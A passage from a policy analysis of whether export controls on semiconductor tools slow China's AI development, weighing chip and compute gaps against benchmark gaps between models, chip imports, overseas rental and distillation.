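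Better evidence would compare restricted tools with similar unrestricted ones. If the controls drove substitution, Chinese suppliers should have gained share faster in the restricted tools, and their customers should stay with them even when a better foreign machine is available. Fabs should return to foreign suppliers as soon as they are allowed to if the controls mainly caused delay. The published shares do not separate restricted from unrestricted tools, and because fabs must now buy half their equipment domestically, their purchases no longer show what they would prefer.

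Both sides may be right about different periods. Suppose China would have had its own EUV machines by 2045 if ASML had kept selling to it, and will have them by 2038 because ASML did not. The controls would then have kept EUV out of Chinese fabs for nineteen years, but suppliers would have lost their influence seven years sooner. The data so far support the claim that the controls have kept EUV out. They can't yet show whether China's own machine will arrive earlier because of the controls, or by how much.

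Refusing to sell etchers looks like a worse tradeoff because Chinese companies were closer to making good ones. A refusal causes a shorter delay and helps an existing competitor.

### Does a delay in tools delay AI?

By two estimates, China's AI models are only months behind the best publicly available ones, even if its chips are years behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind on 3 December. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI 2026), published in October, gives a longer gap for cybersecurity. It compares closed models with those whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese. Both estimates leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

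The gap in hardware is much wider. *The economics of compute export controls* puts Chinese AI chips three to five years behind in manufacturing. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that without chip exports to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would.

A simple calculation shows how poorly these figures fit together. Suppose computing power were all that mattered, and better methods reduced the computation needed for a given result by the same factor every year. A developer with fewer chips would then reach that result after a delay of:

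delay in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

If methods improved threefold a year, a ratio between 21 and 49 would mean a delay of about 2.8 to 3.5 years. Even a tenfold improvement each year would leave a delay of 16 to 20 months. A Chinese company could shorten the delay by concentrating the country's chips on one training run, but other things must also be closing the gap.

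One is foreign chips. The same article expected Chinese chips to provide only 30 to 40 percent of China's AI computing power by 2026, so most of it came from imports. Some of the Chinese chips were also partly foreign. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Huawei shipped about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and made most of them from TSMC wafers imported before sanctions took effect. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, which are not included in counts of hardware in China. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 chip would reduce the American advantage to as little as 1.2 times. In the same calculation, with methods improving threefold a year, that means a delay of two months.

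Distillation is another explanation for the narrower gap. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it contributed. A Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an American official as saying that Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A developer can use distillation to follow a stronger model but not to overtake it.

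The small gap between models is poor evidence that controls on tools have either failed or worked, because most of the computing power behind Chinese models came from chips that those controls would not have stopped. A fairer test would be whether a company can train a leading model using only chips from Chinese fabs, without using another developer's outputs.

The shortage of chips may matter more once a company has trained its model. Every user's request takes computing power, and the American Enterprise Institute argues that Chinese developers don't have enough of it to serve customers around the world. The effect is hard to judge even here, because Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro's weights and a company abroad can run the model on Nvidia's chips.

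A toolmaking state that refuses to supply scanners to a country might therefore limit for years how many AI systems that country can run, provided other governments also restrict the sale and rental of chips. Judging by the late-2026 estimates, the refusal would probably keep a particular capability out of the country's reach for only months.
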